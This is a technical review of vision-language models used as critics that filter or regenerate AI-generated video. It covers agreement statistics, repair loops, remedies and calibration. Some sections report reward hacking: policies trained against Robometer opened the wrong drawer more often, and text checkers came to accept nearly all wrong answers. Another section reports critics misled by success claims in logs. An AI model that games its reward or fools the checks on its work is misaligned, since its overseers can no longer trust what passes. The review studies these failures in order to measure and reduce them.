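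Kappa also falls as good clips become rarer, even for a critic that can tell good clips from bad. A critic that accepts 90% of good clips and 10% of bad ones is right 90% of the time whatever the base rate. If half the clips are good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If only 5% are good, the same critic accepts 14% of all clips, chance agreement rises to 82%, and kappa drops to 0.43. Only 32% of the clips it accepts are then good.

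Kappa is also 0.43 if 95% of the clips are good. In that case, 99% of the accepted clips are good, but only 32% of the rejected clips are bad. The accepted clips can therefore be useful even when kappa is low, and kappas from tests with different proportions of good clips are not comparable.

The same effect helps to explain the low kappa for consequences in *ICAT*. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

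chance agreement = (accuracy − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

For Gemini 3.0 Pro, chance agreement is about 56% for the risky action and 64% for the consequence, so the same accuracy would give a lower kappa on the consequence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance agreement on the consequence rises to 71%. Because the clips and human labels were the same, the newer model must have given the common scores more often. That explains why its accuracy rose by five points while its kappa rose by only 0.05.

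### Human disagreement and ambiguous clips

If people disagree about a clip, no critic can agree with all of them. The annotators in *WORLDJEN* agreed with one another on which clip was better 66.9% of the time on average. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

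q² + (1 − q)².

This equals 0.669 when q is about 0.79. A critic that was always right would then agree with any one person only about 79% of the time, and with the majority of three people about 89% of the time. A very good critic can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

Human disagreement explains much less of the gap in *ICAT*. Pairs of annotators agreed on the starting conditions in 97% of clips and on the action in 96%. By the same calculation, each annotator is right about 98% of the time, and the majority of three is almost always right. Nearly all of the errors counted against Gemini on those two checks would then be real errors rather than mistakes in the human labels.

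The calculation assumes that annotators make independent mistakes. If a fault is so brief that all three annotators miss it, they will agree on the wrong label, and a critic that catches the fault will lose a point. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't show that their labels are correct.

Researchers often remove ambiguous clips before measuring agreement, which raises the score. Suppose a critic agrees with people on 95% of 700 clear clips and 60% of 300 ambiguous ones. Its overall agreement is 84.5%, but a paper that drops the ambiguous clips will report 95%. Removing them is reasonable if they have no right answer, but a working filter still has to accept or reject them, so the paper should at least report the share of clips it removed.

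Removing items on which raters disagree can strengthen or weaken a study's conclusion, depending on the result. Cudlenco and colleagues kept only videos on which the raters were unanimous, which strengthens their finding that frontier models did little better than chance. In StoryEval, removing the prompts with weak agreement makes the critic look better than it is. *CaliBench* avoids the problem by keeping unreadable clips in the test and giving them their own label, which makes it possible to calculate how often Gemini reports an outcome for a clip that doesn't clearly show one.

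### Does agreement justify filtering?

Agreement with human raters shows that a critic can filter generated video only if several unstated premises hold. The critic must agree with people on individual clips, and on the bad clips as well as on average. The human labels must measure what the filter is meant to catch. The filter must also receive clips similar to those in the test and answer a similar question about them.

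A high correlation with human rankings or preferences does not establish that a critic agrees with people on individual clips. *ICAT*, *CaliBench* and *LIME* compare individual verdicts with human ones, and in all three the critic agreed with people well above chance overall. For these critics, the argument depends on its remaining premises.

A critic can agree with human raters on most items even when many of the items it accepts are failures. Sun and colleagues had people judge 450 of the camera paths, and Gemini agreed with them on 91.3%. People passed 21.6% of the paths and Gemini passed 28.0%. These percentages imply that Gemini accepted 92 of the 97 paths that people passed and 34 of the 353 that they rejected, a false accept rate of 9.6%. Because people rejected most of the paths, those 34 made up 27% of the paths Gemini accepted. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the accepted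 paths are used.

Human labels may also measure something different from what the filter needs. In *ICAT*, a clip scores zero for its consequence if the documented accident does not appear. Two new annotators reviewed 1,385 clips that had the right starting conditions and action but scored zero for consequence, and found a different but plausible accident in 117 of them (8.5%). A filter meant to keep any realistic accident should accept those 117 clips, but the original labels would count each acceptance as an error. When Lai and colleagues had three safety experts review 300 of the test cases, a majority of the experts also found fault with 49 of them, for reasons such as missing information or the wrong severity.

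A filter may also face a different mix of clips. Annotators in *ICAT* had already chosen each clip in the comparison as the best of eight, whereas a filter would have to judge all eight. A smaller share of the clips would then be good, which would lower precision. If only 5% of camera paths were successful and Gemini's error rates were the same as on the 450 paths, 34% of its accepts would be right, down from 73%.

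A model's agreement with human raters depends at least as much on the question it is asked as on the mix of clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 7% of the bad clips in *CaliBench*, where it had to find a readable outcome, but 67% in Cudlenco and colleagues' test, where it had to spot vanishing objects.

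## What happens when the verdict filters or regenerates clips

A filter judges each clip once, while a repair loop keeps generating clips until the critic accepts one. In both, how often the critic accepts bad clips and rejects good ones determines how much bad video reaches the output and how many clips the developer has to generate.

### The arithmetic of a repair loop

Take the critic from the first section, with b = 0.9 and a = 0.2, and a generator whose clips are good 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Each attempt ends the loop with probability

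pb + (1 − p)a = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41,

so the loop needs 1/0.41, or about 2.4, clips per accepted clip. As before, 66% of the accepted clips are good. The table compares this critic with a stricter one that has the same discrimination.

| Threshold | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Clips per accepted clip | Accepted clips that are good | Clips per good accepted clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | 2.4 | 66% | 3.7 |
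| Strict | 68% | 5% | 4.2 | 85% | 4.9 |

The strict loop generates 72% more clips than the lenient loop for each clip it accepts, but only 32% more for each good clip it accepts, because more of the lenient loop's accepted clips are bad.

Allowing more attempts does not raise precision if the attempts are independent. With the lenient critic, each new clip has a 27% chance of being good and accepted and a 14% chance of being bad and accepted, however many clips were rejected before it, so 66% of accepted clips are good in every round. A higher limit only increases the share of requests that get an accepted clip, from 79% with three attempts to 93% with five.

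Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes later accepts worse. Suppose half the prompts yield a good clip 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so the average is still 30%. In the first round, 66% of the lenient critic's accepts are good. Easy prompts tend to leave the loop early, so by the fourth round only 49% of accepts are good. If the loop runs until every prompt has an accepted clip, 58% of the final clips are good, compared with 66% if it stops after filtering the first round. A critic whose feedback improves the next prompt counteracts this decline by raising the chance that the next clip is good.

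False accepts also build up when a system joins several clips into one video. If each accepted clip has a 66% chance of being good, independently of the others, three clips are all good 29% of the time. At 85% per clip, that rises to 61%.

### Xu's loop on failed clips

Xu simulated a repair loop of up to four rounds on 36 generated clips that lacked the requested event. Each regeneration drew another labelled clip for the same prompt, which had a 0.85 probability of showing the event. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the frames together with Xu's shorter log, which contains no claim that anyone checked the clip.

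The critic accepted 26 of the 36 failed clips before any repair. The loop replaced the other ten with clips that showed the event. By the end, the critic had accepted every clip, but only ten (28%) were good according to the human labels.

This result did not require a planner to deceive the critic. In one version, a language model chose between regenerating the clip, adding narration and requesting another check. It chose to regenerate all 13 times and still ended with 28% good clips.

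The failed clips that the critic accepts in the first round limit what any repair policy can achieve. If the critic accepts a share α of the failed clips in that round, those clips leave the loop unrepaired, so at most 1 − α of the failed clips can end up good. Here α is 0.72, so the limit is 0.28. Xu reports that the simulation matches the 1 − α limit to two decimals for all five combinations of critic and evidence, but this check uses only the best planner for each combination.

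Later false accepts can lower the result below the ceiling. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B initially accepted 25% of the failed clips, so its ceiling is 75%. With a planner that kept whichever action the critic scored highest, only 69% of the clips ended up good. The critic accepted two more bad clips after an initial reject, possibly because this planner could add narration instead of regenerating the clip.

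With enough rounds, the expected share of good clips is

(1 − α) × qb / (qb + (1 − q)a),

where q is the chance that a regenerated clip is good, and b and a are the critic's acceptance rates for good and bad regenerated clips. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with q = 0.85, a = 0.72 and every good clip accepted, the result is 25%, or nine clips instead of ten. Reaching the ceiling exactly took a little luck. A weaker generator would fall much further short. If q is 0.3, b is 0.9, and both α and a are 0.2, the ceiling is 80% but only 53% of the failed clips end up good.

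Withholding the log raised the share of good clips to 86% with the smaller critic and 92% with the larger one. With the smaller critic, total regenerations rose from 13 to 40, or from 0.36 to 1.11 per failed clip, while the number of repaired clips rose from ten to 31. Each repair took about 1.3 regenerations either way, so the loop with the log used fewer regenerations in total only because it repaired fewer clips.

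### How a weak checker's errors spread

Some systems run a check that takes little compute during production and use a stronger critic at the end. Xu imitated this by writing the 8-billion-parameter model's verdict on the initial clip into the log as PASS or FAIL. The 32-billion-parameter critic then accepted 69% of the clips that had actually failed, up from 25%, and the share of clips that ended up good fell from 75% to 31%. It accepted 25 of the 36 failed clips, almost as many as the 26 that the smaller model had accepted on its own.

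Xu models the stronger critic's new false accept rate as

α + r(1 − α)w,

where α is its own false accept rate, w is the weaker checker's, and r is the chance that a PASS persuades it to accept a clip it would otherwise reject. Xu uses α = 0.08, the critic's rate from the frames alone, and w = 0.72, which gives r = 0.92. However, the log already contained the plan and the success message, which had raised α to 0.25 without any PASS. Starting from that figure gives r = 0.81. The formula also assumes that the two models make independent errors, although they belong to the same family and may miss the same flaws.

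The weak checker raised the stronger critic's false accept rate so much largely because the log had led the checker, too, to accept bad clips. When the checker saw only the frames, its false accept rate (w) was 14%. With that value, Xu's formula predicts a false accept rate of about 20% for the stronger critic instead of 69%.

These results come from stored clips that Xu labelled and critics from a single model family, so they are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in a deployed system.

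### A filter that discards 3% of clips

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* generates driving video for training self-driving systems, including variants of recorded scenes in fog, in snow or at night. Qwen2.5-VL-7B filters the clips, using a prompt that lists seven kinds of fault, including disappearing objects, distorted shapes and breaks in temporal continuity. The model writes out its observations and reasoning before giving a verdict. The prompt allows minor imperfections if the clip stays realistic.

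Ren and colleagues report that the filter discarded 3% of the clips. They don't report its error rates or compare training with and without it. They show that adding the synthetic clips improved lane and vehicle detection, but that result is for the whole pipeline, and the unfiltered clips might have helped as much.

The filter discarded only about 3% of the clips, which limits how much it can have improved the set. If 10% of the clips were bad and every discard was correct, the filter still accepted 70% of the bad ones and raised the share of good clips only from 90% to about 93%. If just 3% were bad, it could have removed all of them without losing any good clips. In *PhyDetEx*, the same model rejected about 14% of the plausible clips, so it was probably much more lenient here, although the prompts and the videos differ.

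### Acceptance and retries in CollabVR

*CollabVR* breaks a visual task, such as making a cup of tea, into up to three steps and generates a clip for each. Its critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 49.5% of the steps on the first attempt, and regenerating the rejected clips raised that to 64.1%. For the remaining 35.9%, the system continued with the best of the rejected attempts, so a rejected clip can still end up in the final video.

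Retries succeeded less often than first attempts. The system made 0.57 regenerations per step on average, and these added 14.7 accepts per 100 steps, so the critic accepted about 26% of the regenerated clips. That is roughly half the rate for first attempts, even though each retry used the critic's diagnosis. The likely reason is that difficult steps make up most of the retries, as in the example with easy and hard prompts. (The average is too low for every finally rejected step to have had two retries, as the paper's description implies.)

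At the end, the critic still rejected 32% of first and second steps and 46% of third steps. The paper attributes the rise to accumulated drift, since each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one, so any distortion the critic accepts carries over. Task difficulty may also contribute, because only the longer tasks reach a third step.

Extra attempts also brought diminishing returns on a second benchmark, which scores clips with fixed rules instead of a VLM. A second attempt improved the score by 4.9%, a third by 1.6%, and a fourth and fifth by less than 1% each.

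Two annotators checked the critics on 250 clips, half of them good:

| Critic | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 34.4% | 1.43 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.4% | 55.2% | 0.80 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.6% | 59.2% | 0.53 | −0.50 |

If Gemini's error rates applied to the run described above, an initial acceptance rate of 49.5% would imply that 30% of the first attempts were good and that only 51% of the accepted clips were. The true share of good clips among those accepted is probably higher, because the error rates come from a sample that pools two benchmarks, and Gemini agreed with people better on the one used for that run.

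At the prices in the paper, four seconds of video from Veo 3.1 cost $0.60 and one check by the critic costs about half a cent. Almost all the money lost to a false reject is therefore the price of generating the next clip.

### Filtering robot data by video alone

A filter can judge the video correctly and still keep bad training data. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) generated robot videos and used another model to infer the robot's movements from the frames. They trained a control policy on the videos and inferred movements, and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks.

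| Filter for the synthetic data | Robot success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| VLM asked about physics violations (DreamGenBench prompt) | 22.8% |
| VLM fine-tuned to judge physics (VideoCon-Physics) | 23.0% |
| *RoboCurate*'s VLM check of arm and hand motion | 24.2% |
| The same VLM check plus a check of the movements | 29.3% |

Each success rate comes from 1,200 trials and has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so none of the VLM-only filters clearly improved on using no filter. The full method clearly did. It replays the inferred movements in a simulator and uses a small trained classifier to compare the replay with the generated video.

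To see what the VLM missed, Kim and colleagues labelled 400 samples by hand and found 27 in which the video was accurate but the inferred movements were wrong. The filter with the DreamGenBench prompt discarded one of the 27 (3.7%), while the full method discarded 19 (70.4%). Accepting the other 26 was an error by the VLM only relative to the filter's purpose of selecting useful training examples. These were not false accepts in the usual sense, because the videos were accurate and the VLM never received the movements.

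The experiment doesn't show why the VLM filters helped so little. The comparison gives robot success but not the share of all samples that each filter removed or its false accept and false reject rates on the videos. A filter that removed almost nothing and one that removed the wrong clips could both leave robot success near 23%.

### Comparing the harm of the two errors

The most direct comparison of false accepts and false rejects comes from robot control, not generated video. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a VLM planner gives a robot short commands. A success detector, also a VLM, repeatedly checks whether the robot has finished the current command, and the planner issues the next one when the detector reports success. The researchers corrupted the detector's answers with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%,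 adding false accepts in one set of runs and false rejects in another.

A 10% error rate did no harm. At higher rates, false accepts drastically reduced the robot's success, while false rejects had a moderate effect. After a false accept, the planner moves on even though the object may still be on the table. The detector can correct a false reject when it checks again moments later. If it misses a finished command half the time, independently at each check, it misses the command four times in a row only about 6% of the time.

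Hu and colleagues warn that treating errors as independent from frame to frame may understate the harm of false rejects. A real detector that misses a success in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the robot wastes time on a command it has already completed.

In a repair loop, a false reject discards a good clip, and the next attempt gives a bad clip another chance to pass. False rejects therefore lower precision as well as increasing the number of attempts. In the example with p = 0.3, if the critic accepts 68% of the good clips instead of 90% and still accepts 20% of the bad ones, precision falls from 66% to 59%. A strict threshold improves precision only because it lowers the acceptance rate for bad clips by a larger factor than the rate for good clips. If the critic rejects every good clip for some prompt, the loop can end only at the limit on attempts or with a false accept.

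### Losing unusual clips

False rejects can also change the mix of good clips that survive. Suppose 10% of the good clips show something unusual, and the critic accepts 30% of these and 97% of the others. Its overall false reject rate is only about 10%, but unusual clips fall from 10% of the good clips generated to about 3% of the good clips accepted. Generating more clips to replace the rejected ones mostly adds ordinary clips.

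This matters most when a developer wants synthetic data for the rare events it shows. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* includes examples such as a moose crossing a snowy street and a road between burning houses. A filter that judges realism could mistake such content for a fault. The paper's filter discarded too few clips to have removed much of the dataset, but Ren and colleagues do not break the discards down by type of scene, so a rare category could have lost a large share of its clips.

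A strict critic can reject many good clips. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a VLM that judged clips of a robot moving a can. Tuning its instruction on three demonstrations cut the false accept rate from 26.1% to 0%, but the tuned critic accepted only 68.8% of the successful clips. The figures do not show whether the rejected successes involved unusual grips or camera angles, but if they did, a policy trained on the accepted clips would have fewer examples of those grips and angles.

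### Training against the critic's score

When a developer trains a generator to earn high scores from a critic, the critic's errors shape what the generator learns to produce. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which scores recorded robot video from 1 to 5, overrating a failure and underrating a success. The model gave a 5 to a clip that ends with a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to lie on, and a 2 to a clip in which the robot successfully opened a drawer. Rewarding the failure can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and underrating the success weakens the signal the robot should learn from.

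The best-measured case also involves robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight frames whether the robot succeeded. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

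Robometer had looked reliable before training. It separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Its AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54. In a related experiment on the same task, it accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and 73% of the successes at its developers' recommended cutoff.

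Luo and colleagues explain the result by comparing each outcome's score with the average score of the attempts it can replace. Training makes outcomes above that average more common. Suppose a robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, and training triples the weight of the first two because they score equally well. After rescaling to 100%, the shares are 31%, 26% and 43%, so successes and wrong-drawer failures have both nearly doubled.

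The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where training against Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% but raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed.

Studies of text models show that a checker's error rate may change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers that accepted wrong numerical answers close to the correct one. During training, their false accept rate climbed to nearly 100%, meaning they accepted almost all the wrong answers the models still gave. The damage was worse when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, which pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

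False rejects can also change what a model learns to produce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. A video generator might similarly stop showing an event in a correct way if its critic kept rejecting those clips. In other work the review covers, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a text model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those cutoffs may not hold for video.

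None of these experiments trained a video generator against a VLM's accept-or-reject verdicts, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. If training removes the obvious failures first, the bad clips that remain are near misses, which are the hardest to reject, and the critic's false accept rate rises even though the critic has not changed. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) gives the closest warning, identifying this problem in robots that a VLM monitors.

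## Training, narrower questions and several judges as remedies

Raising the acceptance threshold already reduces false accepts, but it increases false rejects. A remedy that takes extra data, computation or labour should do more than that, ideally by lowering both error rates.

### Training on matched pairs

Wang and colleagues trained a physics critic, PhyDetEx, on pairs of videos that differ in one physical event. For each pair, they took a real video and had a language model rewrite its caption so that one event became impossible while the setting and objects stayed the same. A video generator then turned the new caption into a clip. Because both videos in a pair show the same kind of scene, the critic can't learn to accept or reject videos by the type of scene.

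The generator sometimes fails to show the impossible event, so the researchers told a VLM that the clips were generated and had it check each one for the event. The check left 2,588 pairs, but it also removed any violation the VLM missed, so the hardest cases are probably scarce in the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The target output for each video is "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation. Training raises the probability of each token in that output, given the video and the preceding tokens, so the critic learns to give its verdict first and then justify it.

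On the researchers' own test set, the tuned model caught 75.6% of the implausible clips and accepted 89.2% of the plausible ones, compared with 57.2% and 86.4% for the base model. The drop in false rejects could be chance, but the improvement in discrimination is too large for that. The rise in d', from 1.28 to 1.93, is about 3.5 times its standard error. If the base model had matched the tuned model's catch rate only by using a stricter threshold, it would have accepted only about 72% of the plausible clips.

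Every plausible video in the training data is real and every implausible one is generated, so a model could learn to reject whatever looks generated. That shortcut can't fully explain the result. The plausible half of the test set includes 102 generated clips, and the tuned model rejected only 27 plausible clips in total. Even if all 27 were generated, it accepted 74% of the plausible generated clips, compared with 24% of the implausible ones.

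In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result from training. They used point-tracking software to trace the paths of objects through a video, and added a component to existing VLMs that links the parts of successive frames lying on the same object's path. This should make it easier to detect an object that jumps or vanishes. They trained only this component and the layer that passes visual information to the language model, using 3,482 real and generated videos with questions and answers.

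People checked the models' written answers and found that, after training, LLaVA-NeXT correctly explained 52.7% of implausible clips, up from 3.3%. Its share of correct answers on real clips fell from 98.7% to 47.3%. Motamed and colleagues also measured plain verdicts, which are closer to a critic's job. The table shows these results before and after training, along with results from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the new component.

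| Training | Test | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyDetEx | Own test set | 86.4% → 89.2% | 42.8% → 24.4% | 1.28 → 1.93 | −0.46 → −0.27 |
| PhyDetEx | Impossible Videos | 69.8% → 87.1% | 35.1% → 13.6% | 0.90 → 2.23 | −0.07 → −0.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-NeXT | ImplausiBench | 98.7% → 45.3% | 90.0% → 16.7% | 0.94 → 0.85 | −1.75 → +0.54 |
| TRAVL training of LLaVA-NeXT | ImplausiBench | 98.7% → 57.3% | 90.0% → 16.0% | 0.94 → 1.18 | −1.75 → +0.41 |

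Ordinary fine-tuning made LLaVA-NeXT far stricter but no better at telling the clips apart. The tracking component may have improved discrimination somewhat, but the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Motamed and colleagues rightly argue that ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer comparison, because the original model scored well on real clips by accepting nearly everything. A developer still has to decide whether to use a critic that rejects 43% of real, plausible videos.

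TRAVL training makes LLaVA-NeXT stricter, which would raise its precision from 11% to 28% if one clip in ten were good. PhyDetEx's large gain on Impossible Videos deserves less weight than the gain on its own test set, because the plausible clips in Impossible Videos are all real, and a critic could score well by telling real video from generated video. Both methods train the critic on physics, which may not help it notice a missing action, such as a woman never drinking from her mug.

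### Looking up similar cases

*PhysMRV* uses the TRAVL training videos without changing the critic's weights. It turns them into a searchable memory in which each entry holds a caption, a list of physical events and a rule, along with signs that a clip obeys the rule and signs that a clip breaks it. For example, an object that vanishes with no visible cause is a sign that the clip breaks a rule about objects continuing to exist.

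For a new clip, a VLM writes a caption and a list of events. The software finds the 50 stored entries whose captions and questions are most similar, then ranks them by how closely their events match. It scores each pair of events on type, objects, change of state, visible evidence and timing, weighted equally. For each event in the new clip, it takes the score of the best match in the stored entry, then averages these scores. The critic receives the rules from the top three entries, each from a different branch of physics, and checks the clip against them.

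In one test clip, a yellow ball rolls behind a block and a white ball comes out. Qwen3-VL accepted the clip when asked directly but rejected it when given rules about continuity and unexplained changes of motion. On GRASP, three examples matched for relevance gave accuracies 2.6 to 4.0 points higher than three random ones.

The full method had these effects on the two sets of simulated clips:

| Critic | Test | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c |
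|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | IntPhys2 | 75.9% → 81.0% | 76.1% → 73.1% | −0.01 → 0.26 | −0.71 → −0.75 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | IntPhys2 | 98.6% → 82.0% | 98.8% → 75.1% | −0.06 → 0.24 | −2.23 → −0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL | GRASP | 94.5% → 66.4% | 97.8% → 50.4% | −0.41 → 0.41 | −1.81 → −0.22 |

Only Qwen3-VL on IntPhys2 improved on both error rates. InternVL's false reject rate on IntPhys2 rose from 1% to 18%, although the researchers describe the results on that benchmark as free of any trade-off for both models. On GRASP, Qwen3-VL's large drop in false accepts came with a false reject rate of 34%, much as InternVL's did. Discrimination improved in all three rows, but it started at or below zero, and a d' of 0.4 is still too low for a useful filter.

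### Asking about specific faults

The *PhysicsLENS* experiments changed only the question. In the standard version, ten VLMs rated a video's physical plausibility from 1 to 4. In the narrower version, they used the same scale but were told to count only certain errors: objects that pass through each other, appear or vanish, float, change shape impossibly, or move with nothing touching them. They were also told to ignore whether the robot completed its task and how much motion there was.

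The table shows the AUC for five of the models on 320 clips. The last column adds measurements that software takes from the video without a VLM.

| Critic | Standard question | Specific errors | Specific errors plus measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
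| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Eight of the ten models improved with the narrower question. A shift in threshold cannot explain this, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. If Qwen3-VL-32B's scores for good and bad videos follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between the two peaks would give false accept and false reject rates of about 46% each with the standard question and 32% each with the narrower one. The narrower question adds no running cost, but 32% is still a high error rate.

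The gain also appeared outside robot video. On 926 clips from VideoPhy-2, a set of generated videos with human ratings, the AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.720 for Qwen3-VL-32B and by 0.04 to 0.07 for two smaller Qwen models. The researchers left out clips with middling human ratings, so the AUCs would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

The measurements come from tracking points and estimating motion. When the VLMs had to identify which physics problem a clip showed, if any, their mean AUC for detecting a violation was 0.58. Adding the measurements raised it to 0.72, but the measurements alone reached 0.70, so the VLMs contributed little to the combined score. By contrast, the table shows that the measurements added nothing to Qwen3-VL-32B, a strong critic, when it was asked a good question.

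Some of the agreement with human ratings may come from recognising the generator. On the 119 clips whose prompts specified a hidden property, such as an unusually thick liquid, giving every clip its generator's average rating produced an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility. The full system, which combines ten VLMs with the measurements, reached 0.71. But it reached 0.67 when clips were compared only with others from the same generator, which the average rating can't tell apart. The human labels are also uncertain, because each clip has only one set of ratings.

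### Checking each reported fault

Asking a VLM to look for faults can make it invent them, as GPT-4V did with the household videos. *RoboGaze* reduces this problem by separating the search for faults from the decision to report them. A VLM first lists the steps of the robot's task and describes the opening scene. It then matches each four-second window of the video to a step. For each step, the system selects up to three of six specialist prompts, on topics such as physical contact or the shape of the robot's body. Every suspected fault comes with a time span and evidence. Another prompt checks it against the frames and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with a duplicate.

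Of the benchmark's 914 generated robot clips, 210 contain no fault. If any reported fault counts as a reject, the false reject rate averaged 83% across eight VLMs with ordinary step-by-step prompting and was 15% with the full system. In a smaller sample, people reported no faults in 93% of the clean clips.

In tests with Gemma4-31B, the model reported no faults in 11% of clean clips with step-by-step prompting, 58% when a single prompt gave it all the definitions and context, and 86% with the full system. Removing the final check lowered that share from 86% to 21%, but raised the share of severe faults found from 91% to 94%. The check therefore prevents many false rejects while causing the system to miss a few more faults, a result that changing the threshold alone probably would not achieve. The false accept rate on whole clips is unknown, because the recall figures count faults, and a clip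 with several faults may be rejected for any of them.

The researchers also used the system to keep the best half of 240 generated demonstrations. Severe faults remained in 5% of cases, compared with 11% for the best competing method. The researchers warn that the final check can suppress brief, rare faults, and that the system is more expensive than a single judge because it calls the VLM many times.

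### When voting helps

Voting works best when critics are usually right and make different mistakes. Suppose three independent critics each accept 90% of good clips and 20% of bad ones. A majority vote accepts 97% of the good clips and 10% of the bad ones, so both error rates fall. But if each critic accepts 95% of the good clips and 70% of the bad ones, a majority vote accepts 99% of the good clips and 78% of the bad ones, which makes the bias toward acceptance worse.

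Different critics can also share mistakes, as repeated runs of one model do. If each critic accepts 20% of bad clips, and half of those clips have flaws that none of the critics can detect, a majority vote of three accepts about 13% of the bad clips. Adding more critics cannot bring this below 10%.

Studies of text judges suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges would, even when all ten agreed. A standard formula for the effective number of judges is

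n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.21 reduces ten judges to about 3.5, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel is worth fewer than five.

The judges' errors remained correlated even when the judges used different model families, prompts or training seeds, although two judges that differed only in training seed shared more errors than two different models did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports even stronger dependence and almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of independent judges.

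In the test by Cudlenco and colleagues, a majority vote of three frontier models judged only two more of the 94 video clips correctly than the best single model did. Because GPT-5.2-Pro rejected almost everything, the majority usually accepted a clip only when both Gemini and Claude did. This made the vote stricter than either of those two alone, but both were lenient and tended to accept the same invalid clips.

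Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* that pooling reliable and unreliable judges did not necessarily improve the result. Five VLMs rated written answers to questions about recorded videos, and GPT-4o read their reviews and produced a final rating. One judge, Video-LLaVA, gave nearly every answering model an average of about 4 out of 5, and training it to understand video better did not make it a reliable judge. The study did not test the judges on generated clips, and it compared their ratings with those from a debate between language models that had reference answers but could not see the video.

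Similarly, the ten-model panel in *PhysicsLENS* did worse on generated video than its best member. The panel's AUC for plausibility, with the measurements included, was 0.72, while the best member reached 0.75 and 0.76 on the two parts of the data. Averaging gave equal weight to models that were close to chance. The best model's scores are somewhat inflated because it was chosen from the ten after seeing the results, but the comparison suggests that a developer should test the individual critics before paying for a panel.

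### Calibrating a critic before using it

Whichever remedy developers use, they still need to test the critic on their own clips. They should start by drawing clips from the generator in question and having people label them without seeing the critic's verdicts. The sample needs enough of the failures that matter, especially near misses, and developers should record error rates separately for each kind of failure. Clips that people cannot decide on should stay in the sample under their own label.

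The number of bad clips determines how low a false accept rate the test can establish. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false accepts in n independent bad clips would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so a critic that rejects all of 59 bad clips has a false accept rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If it accepts some of them, the test needs more clips:

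| False accepts in the sample | Bad clips needed to bound the rate at 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 181 |

The developer should fix the sample size in advance, because adding clips until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A critic with an actual false accept rate of 2% would make no errors on 59 bad clips only 30% of the time, but it would make four or fewer on 181 bad clips 70% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted four of Xu's 59 bad clips, so its actual false accept rate could be as high as about 15%. The same calculation applies to false rejects of good clips.

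With both error rates measured at several thresholds, the developer can choose among them by cost. Let A be the cost of a false accept and R the cost of a false reject. The average cost per clip is

p(1 − b)R + (1 − p)aA,

where p is the base rate, b the share of good clips accepted and a the false accept rate. Compare the lenient threshold from the repair loop example (b = 0.9, a = 0.2) with the strict one (b = 0.68, a = 0.05). If 30% of the clips are good, the strict threshold is cheaper once a false accept costs more than about 0.6 times as much as a false reject. If 90% are good, a false accept has to cost about 13 times as much. The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measure the error rates on the rest, since a threshold that looks best on a given set of clips partly fits their peculiarities.

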